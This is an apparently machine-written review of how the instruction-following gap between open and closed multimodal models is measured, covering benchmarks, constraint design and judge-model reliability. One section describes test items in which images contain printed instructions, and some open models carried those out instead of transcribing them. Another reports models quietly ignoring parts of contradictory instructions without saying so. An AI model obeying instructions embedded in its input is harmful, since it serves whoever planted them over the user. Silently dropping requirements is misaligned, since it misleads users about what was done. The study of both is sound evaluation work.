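# The instruction-following gap between open and closed multimodal language models, and how it is measured

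## Open and closed multimodal models, and what it means to follow an instruction

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes video or sound, together with text, and replies in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read receipts and answer questions about charts. Their requests often include requirements for the answer, such as a length of two sentences, no brand names or a fixed list format. In published tests, open models, whose weights anyone can download, have met such requirements less often than closed models, which customers can reach only through the developer's own service.

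Someone chatting about a holiday photo will hardly mind an answer in four sentences instead of three, but such deviations matter when another program reads the answer. A firm that uses a model to turn photographed invoices into JSON, a text format that software can parse, needs output that contains only JSON. IFEval, the text-only test from *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), includes this requirement. It has a second, looser scoring rule that deletes the first line of an answer before checking it, in order to skip openers such as "Sure, here it is:". The firm's software would fail on such an opener unless somebody added a similar rule.

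Switching to a closed model is not always possible. *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) lists high costs, delays and privacy among the problems with relying on commercial services. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss family of open models, gives independent deployment and control over data flows as reasons for building such models. A hospital that is not allowed to send its scans to an outside company must either accept the way an open model formats its answers or find a way to change it.

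### How the models are built and trained

The usual design has three parts, which Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MME-Survey*, set out for images as follows. A vision encoder turns the picture into numerical features. A connector converts those features into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model, or language backbone, receives picture and request as one sequence and produces the answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. In symbols, the probability of an answer of *L* tokens is

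$$p(w_o \mid w_V, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}, w_V, w_T)$$

where *w_V* stands for the processed image, *w_T* for the text of the request and *w_{<t}* for the part of the answer that already exists. A requirement such as "at most 20 words" enters this formula only as a few more tokens in *w_T*. No component counts words or looks for bullet points. If the answer comes out at 20 words, that is because training has made such answers likely, so a search for the cause of the gap has to look hard at training.

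LLaVA, an open model from 2023, shows that adding vision to a language model can require few new components. *Multimodal Foundation Models* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2023) describes how LLaVA's developers joined an existing vision encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna, with a single projection matrix. They first trained only that matrix, on images with captions. Then they trained the matrix and the language model together on 158,000 instructions with answers. No strong multimodal model was publicly available to supply these examples, so they had a text-only version of GPT-4 generate them from captions and the coordinates of the objects in each image.

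Some newer models drop the separate encoder. Xu and colleagues convert each image into discrete codes beforehand and add 131,072 such codes to the vocabulary of Apertus 1.5, which then handles them like words. They report that Gemma 4 12B projects raw image patches straight into its embedding space.

Models are trained in several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, typically including the captions of images. This gives it general knowledge and teaches it to relate images to text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which Fu and colleagues call instruction tuning, then trains it on instructions paired with good answers. Preference tuning, commonly done with direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one labeled, to make the model's answers more like the preferred ones. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own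 answers and is rewarded for good ones. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as a short program that counts the words in an answer and gives a reward if the count is right. Xu and colleagues put Apertus 1.5 through SFT, then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, then DPO.

The stages after pretraining can matter more than a model's size. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. They then trained a reward model to predict which answers their labelers would prefer, and used its predictions as the reward in reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

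### What "open" leaves closed

Weights are the learned numbers that map a model's inputs to its outputs. Whoever has them can run the model, keep a fixed copy and train it further. Researchers disagree about whether releasing the weights is enough to make a model "open source". *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) argues that it is not, because studying a model involves studying its training data and procedures. Xu and colleagues are stricter still, counting a model as fully open only if its developers release weights, data, code, training recipes and the written values that guide its behavior.

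Multimodal models add a middle case between open weights and full openness, because the backbone and the visual training can differ in how open they are. *AMALIA-VL* (2026), the report on a Portuguese model, places Qwen, Gemma and GLM among the less transparent open models because their developers release weights but keep the training data and key details private. In the middle case, developers publish all their image-and-text training data but start from a backbone that outsiders cannot reproduce. Fully open projects release the materials for both. When a model in the middle case ignores word limits, the cause is hard to trace, since outsiders can inspect the visual training but the habit may come from the backbone. Partial release is common among text models too. The sample in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, includes 27 entries with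 open weights and little else, and 14 with substantial access to code and data.

A company that releases its model's weights may still disclose little else. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of disclosure. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30 points. IBM and AI21 Labs, which also release weights, averaged 81. No company in the index, open or closed, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports results, which makes scores harder to compare.

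An outsider can see only the requests sent to a closed model, its answers and whatever the developer chooses to publish, which often leaves out the model's size and training data. Li and colleagues could only enter "Unknown" under "Model Details" for GPT-4. An experimenter can retrain an open model with one factor changed and see how its word counts change, but can only guess how the closed model it is being compared with was built.

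Even the input to a closed model may be partly hidden. A developer can place a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the customer's message. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the correct one, which he took as confirmation that hidden text had supplied it. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. A hidden date is harmless, but a hidden request for brevity or a certain layout would alter the results of a test of exact requirements, and the tester would attribute the effect to the model. By contrast, Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude chat product, as Willison notes elsewhere.

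### Three things called instruction following

Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rate each answer's overall quality from 1 to 7. The labelers separately recorded whether the answer failed to follow the correct instruction or task, and whether it satisfied a constraint stated in the instruction. Researchers have called all three of these measures "instruction following."

Researchers sometimes use "instruction following" to mean doing the task at all. Li and colleagues describe this as an ability "to know which task to perform", so that a user who asks for a translation does not get a summary. Sometimes researchers mean pleasing the user, which they measure by asking people which of two answers they prefer. And sometimes they mean meeting stated requirements exactly, such as "Write your answer in 2 paragraphs or less", an example from Ouyang and colleagues. A clear and friendly answer in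 three paragraphs does the task and may well please the reader, but it breaks that requirement. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and Graf, 2025) cites demands such as "only answer with yes or no" and reports that even the strongest models of mid-2025 struggled with requirements of this kind.

People can prefer an answer that follows the instruction less closely. Zeng and colleagues assembled 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other departs from it, often in a more engaging tone. They report that human readers and judge models (language models that grade answers) are both often biased toward the more engaging answer. But expert annotators asked only which answer followed the instruction agreed 94% of the time. In two earlier collections of general preferences, human annotators agreed in 66% and 63% of cases, where chance agreement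 would be 50%. Instruction following can be judged objectively far more often than general preference can, so a gap in it is easier to measure.

From here on, instruction following means meeting stated requirements exactly. A *constraint* is a single requirement in an instruction that can be checked separately. An *output constraint* concerns the form or wording of the answer, such as its length. An *image-grounded constraint* is one that a model can meet only by using what the image or video shows.

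### The dog in the picture

*MIA-Bench* (Qian, Ye and colleagues, 2024) contains 400 images, each paired with an instruction that combines several demands. One photograph shows a dog with a man playing a guitar, and a car behind the man. The instruction tells the model to imagine being the dog and to list two objects it can see without moving its head, in bullet points, within 20 words. A judge model scores each demand separately, and the scores add up to a maximum of ten points.

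| Requirement | GPT-4o (closed) | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 (open) | XComposer2 (open) | LLaVA-1.6-34b (open) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the dog's viewpoint, head still | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Two objects | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Bullet points | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Within 20 words | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-4o named the guitar and a car with a visible license plate. The form was perfect, but the dog would have to turn around to see the car. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 kept to the dog's view and mentioned the man, his guitar and a black case, which makes three objects where the instruction asked for two. (The count depends on treating the man as an object. The judge model did the same for XComposer2, whose two objects were the guitar and the person playing it.)

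Both models scored 8, but their faults have little in common. GPT-4o made a mistake about the layout of the scene, while InternVL-Chat-V1.5 made one with a number given in the request, which anyone could spot without looking at the photograph. Fixing these faults would probably require different training data for each. The total score doesn't show this difference, and neither would a count of failures, since each model missed one of four requirements.

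LLaVA-1.6-34b answered "Microphone stand" and "Guitar" and got full marks. One item isn't enough to rank the models, and GPT-4o had the highest average of the 29 models tested over all 400 items.

A model's scores on other visual tests are a poor guide to how precisely it follows instructions. Qian and colleagues averaged six models' ranks on six established tests of visual understanding and reasoning. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 came second on those tests but fifth on MIA-Bench. Claude-3-Opus, a closed model, tied for last on the established tests but came third on MIA-Bench.

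### From visual chat to exact requirements

Early open models failed in obvious ways to give answers in the requested form. According to *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the paper on LLaVA's successor, the original LLaVA fell short on tests that required one-word answers and tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions. InstructBLIP, another model whose training included many short answers, could be terse even when asked for detail.

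The visual chat tests of 2023 were not designed to catch such faults. In LLaVA-Bench, text-only GPT-4 rated answers from 1 to 10, and these ratings were compared with those of reference answers. On the "In-the-Wild" part, which has 60 questions about 24 images, Li and colleagues report relative scores of 73.5% for LLaVA, 71.5% for Microsoft's Bing Chat and 77.8% for Google's Bard. By that measure, an open model had nearly caught up with commercial products within months of GPT-4's release.

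*VisIT-Bench* (Bitton, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) covers a wider range of tasks, with 592 requests from 70 task families. One asks for a catchy country-song title based on the advice printed on a jeep's wheel cover. Crowdworkers picked the better of two answers by accuracy, helpfulness and detail, and had to choose one even if they thought the two equally good. The test was hard enough that the best model beat a human-verified reference answer in only 27.4% of comparisons. But detail counted in an answer's favor, and an answer that exceeded a word limit could still win. Qian and colleagues later described the instruction following in such tests as loosely defined.

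Exact testing came from text-only work. In November 2023, Zhou and colleagues published IFEval, with 541 prompts and 25 types of requirement that a simple program can check. GPT-4 met every requirement in 77% of the prompts. Zhou and colleagues named multimodal use as a future extension, and MIA-Bench followed in 2024 with images and a judge model. MM-IFEval, in 2025, combined constraints on the answer with questions about what the image shows. In January, He, Ju and colleagues (2026) objected in *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* that existing multimodal tests still dealt mainly with verbal instructions, and built VC-IFEval around constraints that depend on the picture. *VCIFBench* (2026) extended exact testing to video in June, with 40 types of constraint across 20 types of task. In September, *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026) extended it to several languages and to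 adversarial cases where instructions in the image and text conflict.

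## Choosing the test instructions

Most multimodal tests of instruction following start from an image and build a request around it. For a picture of chefs at work, *MM-IFEngine* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced MM-IFEval, takes the question "What are the chefs doing?" and adds three constraints. The answer must have 20 to 30 words, capitalize only the first letter of each sentence, and leave out the chefs' gender and any kitchen utensils. The question tests whether a model recognizes cooking, while the constraints test whether it can count words, follow a capitalization rule and leave out specified details. A model could satisfy all three constraints without looking at the picture.

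### From an image to a test item

Test builders first discard images that offer too little to write about. Ding and colleagues drop low-resolution images and measure the content of the rest with two existing models, one that scores visual complexity and one that lists recognizable objects. VC-IFEval, by He and colleagues, uses the same two models and keeps only images with a complexity score above 0.50, which was about the median in a sample of their images, so roughly half are removed. It also favors images with clearly distinguishable objects, because models make mistakes when writing instructions for cluttered scenes. Both filters are sensible, but the resulting tests will contain few of the blurred receipts and nearly blank forms that a firm processing invoices often has to handle.

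For images without a question, Ding and colleagues have GPT-4o choose or adapt a task from a small pool, which includes describing the scene, writing a social media caption and imagining what somebody in the picture feels. Where a dataset already supplies questions, they remove those with multiple-choice options. They found that ordinary visual questions tend to clash with constraints, since a question with a two-word answer can't also be answered in three paragraphs with a metaphor. The pool therefore favors open-ended writing, and a score on such items reflects how well a model writes captions and stories more than how well it finds the total on a bill.

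A language model then selects constraint types that suit the task and writes them out for the image. For MM-IFEval, Ding and colleagues avoid demands such as "exactly 56 words", which they consider unrealistic, and use ranges such as 100 to 150 words instead. Qian and colleagues, who wrote the MIA-Bench prompts by hand, do include exact word counts. A model that is usually off by two or three words will therefore lose points on MIA-Bench but may lose none on MM-IFEval.

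When one request contains five or six constraints, some can contradict each other. Ding and colleagues check for contradictions with a language model, then human annotators, then a language model again. *VCIFBench*, the video test, used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether the video supported the constraints on content, and people revised the results. Its developers repaired or removed instructions that still required details absent from the video or exact words incompatible with the required output language.

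*MM-IFEval-Pro* instead tries each draft instruction on a multimodal model and keeps it only if a program finds that the model's answer meets every constraint. This proves that the remaining instructions can be followed. It also removes every difficult but possible instruction that the model failed, so the finished test is easier than the original pool.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues, in *MMIFEvol*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, filter in the opposite direction and remove easy items. They compute a difficulty score for each instruction *Q* about an image *I* with a reference answer *A*:

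$$\mathrm{VIFD}(Q) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(A \mid I, Q)}{\mathrm{PPL}(A \mid I)}$$

PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. If the instruction makes the reference answer much easier to predict, the ratio is low, and Wang and colleagues drop the item as too easy. They compute the score with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, and later test the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Items selected because they are hard for one Qwen model may well be harder for another Qwen model than for non-Qwen models.

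### How the designs differ

| Benchmark | Test items | Kinds of constraint | Constraints per item | Who writes the items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIA-Bench | 400 | 8 categories | 2.6 on average | People |
| MM-IFEval | 300 compose-level, 100 perception-level | 32 types | 5.1 on average | Models, then people |
| VC-IFEval | 300 | 10 types, all meant to be image-grounded | 6 in the drafts | Models, then people |
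| VCIFBench | 306 on video, plus 100 unsatisfiable | 40 types | Mostly 4 to 7 | Models, then people |
| MM-IFEval-Pro | 1,279 in Chinese and English | 52 types | 3.0 on average | Models, with a trial answer |

MIA-Bench's eight categories are description, length limit, mention, genre, grammar, math, perspective and OCR (reading text in an image). Some cover constraints on the output, such as "use the present tense", while others cover parts of the task itself, such as "describe the sofa" or "read the price on the ticket". Qian and colleagues wrote prompts that a human could answer, that required the image, and that did not contain their own answer, as "What color is the green object?" does.

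MM-IFEval tests the two kinds of demand separately. Its 300 compose-level questions carry output constraints from six groups: text length, mathematics, language and formatting, rhetoric and logic, keywords, and what Ding and colleagues call action, such as imitating a sports commentator. Fourteen of the 32 constraint types belong to language and formatting. Each of the 100 perception-level questions has a single correct answer that depends on close inspection of the image. In one, the model must mentally cover the right half of a poster and list the remaining letters in reading order, separated by commas.

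The ratio of compose-level to perception-level questions affects the measured gap between open and closed models. In Ding and colleagues' results, GPT-4o beat Qwen2-VL-72B, the best open model they tested, by 18 points on compose-level questions but by only one point on perception-level questions. The overall gap was about 14 points because the test had three compose-level questions for every perception-level one. With equal numbers of each, the same scores at each level would have given a gap of less than 10 points.

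*VCIFBench* draws on videos under two minutes long. Of its 40 constraint types, 19 concern format, 11 content, 5 style and 5 the order in which information appears. Its tasks range from reading on-screen text to predicting what happens next. An earlier video test, IF-VidCap, deals mainly with captions, according to *VCIFBench*. (A separate benchmark, MMMT-IF, covers conversations of several turns.)

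*MM-IFEval-Pro* contains only constraints that a program can check. This rules out tone, metaphor and role-play, all of which MM-IFEval includes; Ding and colleagues could write checking programs for only 10 of their 32 constraint types. An advantage is that the program can count words in English but characters in Chinese, and never pair a Chinese answer with a rule about capital letters. Some of the constraints are easy for code to check but hardly anyone requests them, such as requiring an answer that reads the same backward.

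Wang and colleagues arrange their items in a grid that pairs five levels of task, from spotting an object to creative writing, with five levels of constraint, from "answer yes or no" to a humorous style. They also join five such pairs into a single request, reasoning that real requests often contain several tasks. The grid can reveal a weakness that an average would hide. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, did poorly on length limits, often writing more than the instruction allowed.

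The number of constraints in an instruction has a large effect on scores, at least where an instruction counts as passed only if the answer meets all of them. Across the ten models tested on *VCIFBench*, the share of instructions passed fell from 57% with two constraints to 7.5% with eight, although only 12 instructions had eight. This is partly because more constraints give a model more chances to fail, but some constraints also become harder to meet when combined with others. Models met limits on the number of sentences 90% of the time in instructions with at most three constraints, and 70% of the time in those with six or more. A model may need an extra sentence to fit in a detail that another constraint requires. Scores also depend on which constraints are combined. Gemini 3 Pro did better on instructions with five constraints than on those with four, because the ones with four contained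 more of the difficult demands about the video's content.

### Does a constraint have to need the picture?

He et al. argue that tests such as MM-IFEval often measure the language backbone and not the multimodal model as a whole. They withheld the image from a model and gave it an MM-IFEval instruction to imagine being the photographer and explain why they took the picture. The answer had to be written in the style of a journal entry, with a title, three paragraphs and bulleted sub-lists. The model invented a quiet moment on a city street, and He et al. report that its answer fully satisfied the text constraints.

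The example is weaker than they suggest, because the answer they print contains no bulleted sub-lists and a strict judge would have failed it for that. But the missing image didn't cause the omission, and a model could easily have added the bullets without seeing the image. One example also can't show how often models can follow the instructions without the image. Anyone using MM-IFEval could find out by running all 300 compose-level questions with and without their images and comparing the scores.

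VC-IFEval, the test by He and colleagues, uses ten types of constraint tied to the picture. Five concern what is directly visible: position, attributes such as color, comparison, counting, and text in the image. The other five require interpretation, such as judging the mood, inferring causes or imagining the scene at night. Training results suggest that VC-IFEval and MM-IFEval measure partly different abilities. When He and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on image-grounded constraints, its score rose by 8.8 points on VC-IFEval but by only 1.5 on MM-IFEval.

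Qian and colleagues had earlier examined the role of the backbone by comparing several models' results on MIA-Bench and the text-only IFEval. The results did not consistently agree, so MIA-Bench evidently measures more than how well models follow text instructions. But MIA-Bench also gives points for describing scenes and reading signs, so the disagreement may come from those parts rather than from the length limits and grammar rules.

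One good reply to He and colleagues is that many users need exactly what the text constraints test. Ding and colleagues included JSON output because they regard it as common and practical. If an invoice program receives broken JSON, its owner has a problem whether or not the backbone caused it. A text constraint attached to an image task fairly tests that situation, as long as the evaluation also checks whether the content is right.

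The other reply is that image-grounded constraints partly measure visual perception. One of VC-IFEval's sample constraints tells the model to count all the visible blue chairs. A model that reports six when there are seven has followed the instruction but miscounted. To keep the two apart, Wang and colleagues score accuracy separately from instruction following. In one of their examples, the instruction asks for a truck's location in JSON. Qwen2.5-VL-7B replied in JSON with the wrong content and received 0 for accuracy and 100 for following. The size of the gap also depends on which score is used. On their single-task items, the open model InternVL3-8B trailed Gemini 2.0 Flash by 12.6 points in accuracy but by 6.3 in following.

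Image-grounded constraints are also hard to write without revealing what the image shows. He and colleagues print a sample from their training set, which they made with the same procedure as their test. The sample is an instruction to describe a modern conference room with a long rectangular table and black office chairs, aligned symmetrically on both sides, and it includes the dark carpet and the large windows. A model without the image could write a decent description by rephrasing the request. This breaks Qian and colleagues' rule against prompts that contain their own answers. To catch such cases in the test, He and colleagues also compare each model's answers with and without the image, and this comparison makes up half of the score.

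It makes sense to measure the gap with both kinds of constraint and report the results separately, because a firm cannot tell from a single average whether it needs a model that interprets images better or one that sticks to the format.

### When the picture contains a request of its own

*MM-IFEval-Pro* includes a set of items that test how models handle images whose text is itself an instruction. The image shows a printed task, such as classifying a restaurant review as positive, negative or neutral, and the user asks only for the text in the picture. The correct response is to copy out the whole task, including the review. Before special training, Qwen3-VL-8B instead carried out the printed task and answered "Negative."

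The printed tasks span 24 categories, including translation, arithmetic and poetry, and vary in font, size and color, but all are easy to read. Plainly visible instructions turned out to be enough, although some earlier attacks of this kind hid nearly invisible ones in photographs. An answer passes if it differs from the printed text by less than about 10% of its characters.

| Model (all open) | Score without these items | Score with them |
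|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 81.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 74.6 | 74.5 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 73.4 | 76.8 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL | 71.4 | 64.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 70.5 | 64.6 |

MiniCPM-V 4.5 scored higher with the competing requests than without them. This is plausible because a model that doesn't get distracted can copy clean printed text more easily than it can follow three constraints about a busy photograph. If the second column is an average over the whole test, these items must make up at least 13% of it, since even a perfect score on a smaller share could not have raised the average that much. Averaging over the whole test would also make the differences between the columns smaller than the effect on the items themselves. MiMo-VL-7B-RL's score fell by almost 7 points, so it did far worse on the competing requests than on everything else, unless those requests make up a very large part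 of the test.

This comparison included no closed models, so it does not yet measure a gap between open and closed models. The items are also narrow because the user always wants a transcription. This makes the right answer easy to check, but a model that copies text faithfully might still obey a printed command when the user wants a summary or a translation.

### Instructions that nobody can satisfy

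*VCIFBench* includes 100 further instructions whose constraints deliberately contradict each other. In 70 of them two constraints conflict, and in the other 30 three do. Each constraint is reasonable by itself, and removing any one of the conflicting constraints makes the rest possible to satisfy. One instruction about a cooking video requires the answer to mention visible ingredients, but also requires every substantive noun phrase to refer only to a person or a utensil. Others set a word limit too small for the required parts, or require the answer to use only visible facts while naming a hidden cause. The models received the video and the instruction with no hint that the constraints conflicted.

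Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave 1,000 responses to 100 instructions whose requirements could not all be met. Only 60 responses stated this, and only 54 identified every constraint involved. For 65 of the instructions, no model's response mentioned the conflict.

The builders then examined more closely 152 responses that were well written and faithful to the video. In about 60% of these, the model satisfied a convenient part of the instruction and overlooked or violated the rest. The model followed the positive requirement in 23 of the 25 cases where one conflicted with a prohibition and the model clearly favored one of the two. It suggested a way to fix the instruction in only eight responses and refused to continue in one.

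This weakness affects users, who may contradict themselves after editing a long request several times. It also affects test writers, because models will hardly ever report a contradiction that slips into an ordinary test set. They will answer fluently, the scorer will mark a constraint as failed, and the item will merely look difficult. Since no model can pass such an item, it also makes the gap look smaller. If a tenth of the instructions are impossible, a 20-point gap in pass rate on the rest will show up as 18 points overall.

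### One good item and one bad one

A good item from *VCIFBench* shows a plant changing over time. The model must decide whether the plant is reviving or wilting, because each case has its own constraints. If the plant is reviving, the answer should describe the improvement and use the present continuous tense. If it is wilting, the answer should describe the decline, mark visible signs of deterioration with double asterisks, and use no word describing the flower's condition more than twice.

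The constraints within each of the two sets can all be met together, and a reader can tell from the answer which branch the model took. The picture matters, but the change is easy to see, so the item doesn't test whether the model can pick out fine visual detail. Some of the source videos come with a reversed version, in which a wilting plant becomes a reviving one, so a model that always picks the same branch will fail one of the two. The limit on repeated words is the weakest part of the item because someone has to decide which words count as descriptive.

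The builders also tested whether models chose a branch because of the video or because of the branch's place in the list, by swapping the order of the two options in 26 cases. Gemini 3 Pro chose correctly in both orders in 21 cases and GPT-5.4 in 17, while the open models Qwen3-VL-8B and MiniCPM-o-4.5 did so in 4 and 2.

The photographer item from MM-IFEval is a bad test instruction for two reasons. It asks for a brief explanation in two main points, each with a bulleted sub-list, and for a title and exactly three paragraphs, the last of them a summary. MM-IFEval counts paragraphs with a program. If the program counts every block of text between line breaks, a natural layout has far more than three paragraphs, and the model must break one rule to keep another. If it ignores titles and lists, the same answer passes. The instruction doesn't specify which count applies, so a failure may show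 only that the model and the program counted differently. And as He and colleagues showed, nothing in the item depends on the photograph. Dropping the sub-lists would remove the first fault, and requiring the journal entry to name two objects in the foreground could fix the second.

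## Scoring the responses

MM-IFEval's 300 compose-level questions contain about 1,500 constraints, so testing ten models on them requires about 15,000 verdicts. Paying people to judge every new model would be slow and expensive, so test builders rely on programs and judge models. The choice of checker affects which answers pass, and the way the verdicts are combined can double the measured gap between open and closed models.

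### Checking one constraint

A program is the best checker for any requirement with a mechanical definition. It returns the same result for the same answer every time, and anybody can read the rule it applies. But the programmer has to decide cases that the instruction leaves open, such as whether "well-lit" counts as one word or two. *MM-IFEval-Pro* uses only programs. *VCIFBench* uses a fixed program for only 7 of its 40 constraint types, including valid JSON, bulleted lists and the absence of contractions.

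For another 11 types, a model first extracts the program's settings from the instruction. For example, it extracts 20 and 30 from "Please write between 20 and 30 words in total", and a program then checks whether the response's word count is in that range. Ding and colleagues use this method in MM-IFEval for the 10 constraint types that code can check, and people reviewed every choice of program and every extracted value.

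Extraction is easy for numbers and harder for vaguer requirements. The wilting-plant item from *VCIFBench* limits repeated descriptive words. To check this, the model extracted seven words to count, including "drooping" and "limp", which occur in the answer but not in the instruction. It left out "curling" and "bending", which describe the plant just as much. The program then counted exactly, but only the words the model had chosen.

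The remaining 22 types go to a judge model, which receives the constraint and the answer and decides directly whether the answer complies. Ding and colleagues do this for requirements such as using "inspiration" or its synonyms at least twice, where no fixed list of words would be enough. For constraints on a video's content, *VCIFBench* splits the requirement into narrower questions, so a developer can see which part of a summary went wrong. For a video of skunks approaching a cyclist on a gravel path, the judge had to decide whether a summary mentioned the rider stopping, the skunks' approach, and their retreat into the vegetation. The answer described a single skunk, so it failed the question about the approach and passed the other two.

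Direct verdicts can be lenient. In the reviving-plant version of the item above, the answer had to use the present continuous consistently. The judge passed an answer containing "The transformation continues" and "the plant's presence becomes more vibrant", both in the simple present.

Tone, style and role-play are harder to judge from one answer, because there is no clear line between, for example, a sad caption and a neutral one. Ding and colleagues therefore have the tested model answer with and without the constraint, and the judge decides whether the constraint made the answer sadder. This gives the judge a baseline, but it measures whether the answer changed in the requested direction rather than whether it meets the constraint. A slightly sadder caption could pass while still sounding cheerful. A model that writes cheerful captions by default may fail a request for cheerfulness, since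 its two answers will hardly differ.

He and colleagues apply the same idea to the picture in VC-IFEval, whose score averages a direct verdict with the comparison of answers written with and without the image:

$$S = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\mathrm{CFA}_i + \mathrm{IIS}_i\right)$$

*N* is the number of items. Constraint-following accuracy (CFA) measures whether the answer meets the constraints. The image influence score (IIS) measures whether the judge prefers the answer written with the image. A model that meets the constraints by guessing gets a high CFA and a low IIS.

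A model that scores 80 for compliance and 50 for image influence gets the same overall score, 65, as one that scores 50 and 80, although a customer would probably prefer the first. Image influence may also depend on what a model does when it has no image. If it replies that it can't see a picture, its answer with the image easily wins the comparison. If it invents a plausible scene, the comparison is closer. Part of the difference between two models' scores could therefore come from how readily each invents a scene. It is also unclear how He and colleagues score compliance, because they describe CFA both as a binary score per item and as the share of constraints satisfied. These can differ greatly when an item has several constraints.

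MIA-Bench scores each response out of ten points instead of marking it pass or fail. Qian and colleagues divide the points among the instruction's components by importance and difficulty. A component that asks for a description is worth six points if the instruction has two components and four if it has three or more. The judge, GPT-4o, can give partial credit, as it did in the dog example.

With these weights, an answer can describe a photo well, exceed the word limit and still get eight points out of ten, though software with a fixed-length field would have to reject it. Giving description more weight also narrows the measured gap between the models, because GPT-4o led LLaVA-NeXT-110b, the best open model in the test, by about 4 points on description and 8 on length limits. The scoring also relies on GPT-4o to count words, a task that Ding and colleagues consider unreliable even for GPT-4o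 and leave to code.

### How far to trust a judge model

For *VCIFBench*, three trained annotators labeled 630 single constraints, and all three agreed on 96% of them. GPT-5, the benchmark's judge, agreed with the majority of the annotators on 88.9%, and the open model GLM-4.5V did so on 84.9%.

Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since a judge that usually answers "met" will often match people who usually answer "met". Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

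$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. GPT-5's kappa was 0.73 and GLM-4.5V's was 0.56, so the gap between the judges is larger after correcting for chance than in the raw percentages. Even GPT-5, if it is right 88.9% of the time and its errors are independent, will get all the verdicts right for only about 70% of instructions that need three.

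For VC-IFEval, He and colleagues report 90% agreement between people and the judge on direct verdicts and 92% on comparisons with and without the image. Both figures are less reassuring because the 400 items came from their preference-training data, not from the test. For the direct verdicts, people looked only at negative samples and checked whether the answers broke the constraints that the judge had marked as broken. The 90% therefore does not measure how often the judge missed violations. He and colleagues also compared their GPT-based judge with the open model Qwen2.5-VL, and the two agreed on 86% of direct verdicts. That makes an open judge a plausible substitute, although both judges could be wrong on verdicts where they agree.

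Missed violations are a serious problem in text-only tests. *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judge models on 653 constraints that people had labeled as met, partly met or not met. Since 555 were labeled as met, a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. The seven models, some tested both with and without reasoning, were right between 77% and 86% of the time. Only three of the eleven set-ups beat 85.0%, each by less than one percentage point.

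The judges did find some of the violations. Lee and colleagues also report macro-F1, which scores a judge on each label and weights the three labels equally. A judge that always answered "met" would score about 0.31, while the best judge tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, reached 0.64. Judges did worst on partly met constraints, which they labeled "met" more often than "partly met". In benchmarks that allow only two verdicts, judges still have to assign borderline answers to one of them.

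Lenient judging usually makes the gap look smaller. Suppose a judge passes a share *s* of the constraints that a model really met and a share *f* of those it broke. A model with a true pass rate of *p* then gets a measured rate of *sp + f(1 − p)*, and the measured difference between two models is

$$(s - f)(p_1 - p_2)$$

With *s* at 0.95 and *f* at 0.25, a true gap of 12 points would appear as 8.4. This assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of error on both models' answers. If it favors one model, the measured gap can be too large or even have the wrong sign.

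GPT-4o might favor its own answers when it is the judge. To test for this, Qian and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade its own answers and GPT-4o's. It gave GPT-4o 89.8 and itself 85.9, a lead of 4.0 points for GPT-4o. With GPT-4o as the judge, the lead was 4.1. Neither model seems to have favored itself, but both are closed, so the test can't show whether closed judges favor closed models over open ones.

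Qian and colleagues also had four OpenAI models grade the same eight models. The top five finished in the same order every time, and only the sixth and seventh places changed under one judge. Repeated runs with GPT-4o as judge varied by around 1%. The size of the gap was much less stable than the ranking, as GPT-4o's lead over the open model MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 shows:

| Judge | GPT-4o | MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | Lead |
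|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 89.7 | 78.1 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o, November 2024 version | 89.9 | 78.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 91.0 | 79.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4 | 73.7 | 7.6 |

GPT-4o-mini gave both models lower scores, but the leading model's score fell more. Someone who switched to this cheaper judge between two rounds of testing could conclude that a third of the gap had disappeared.

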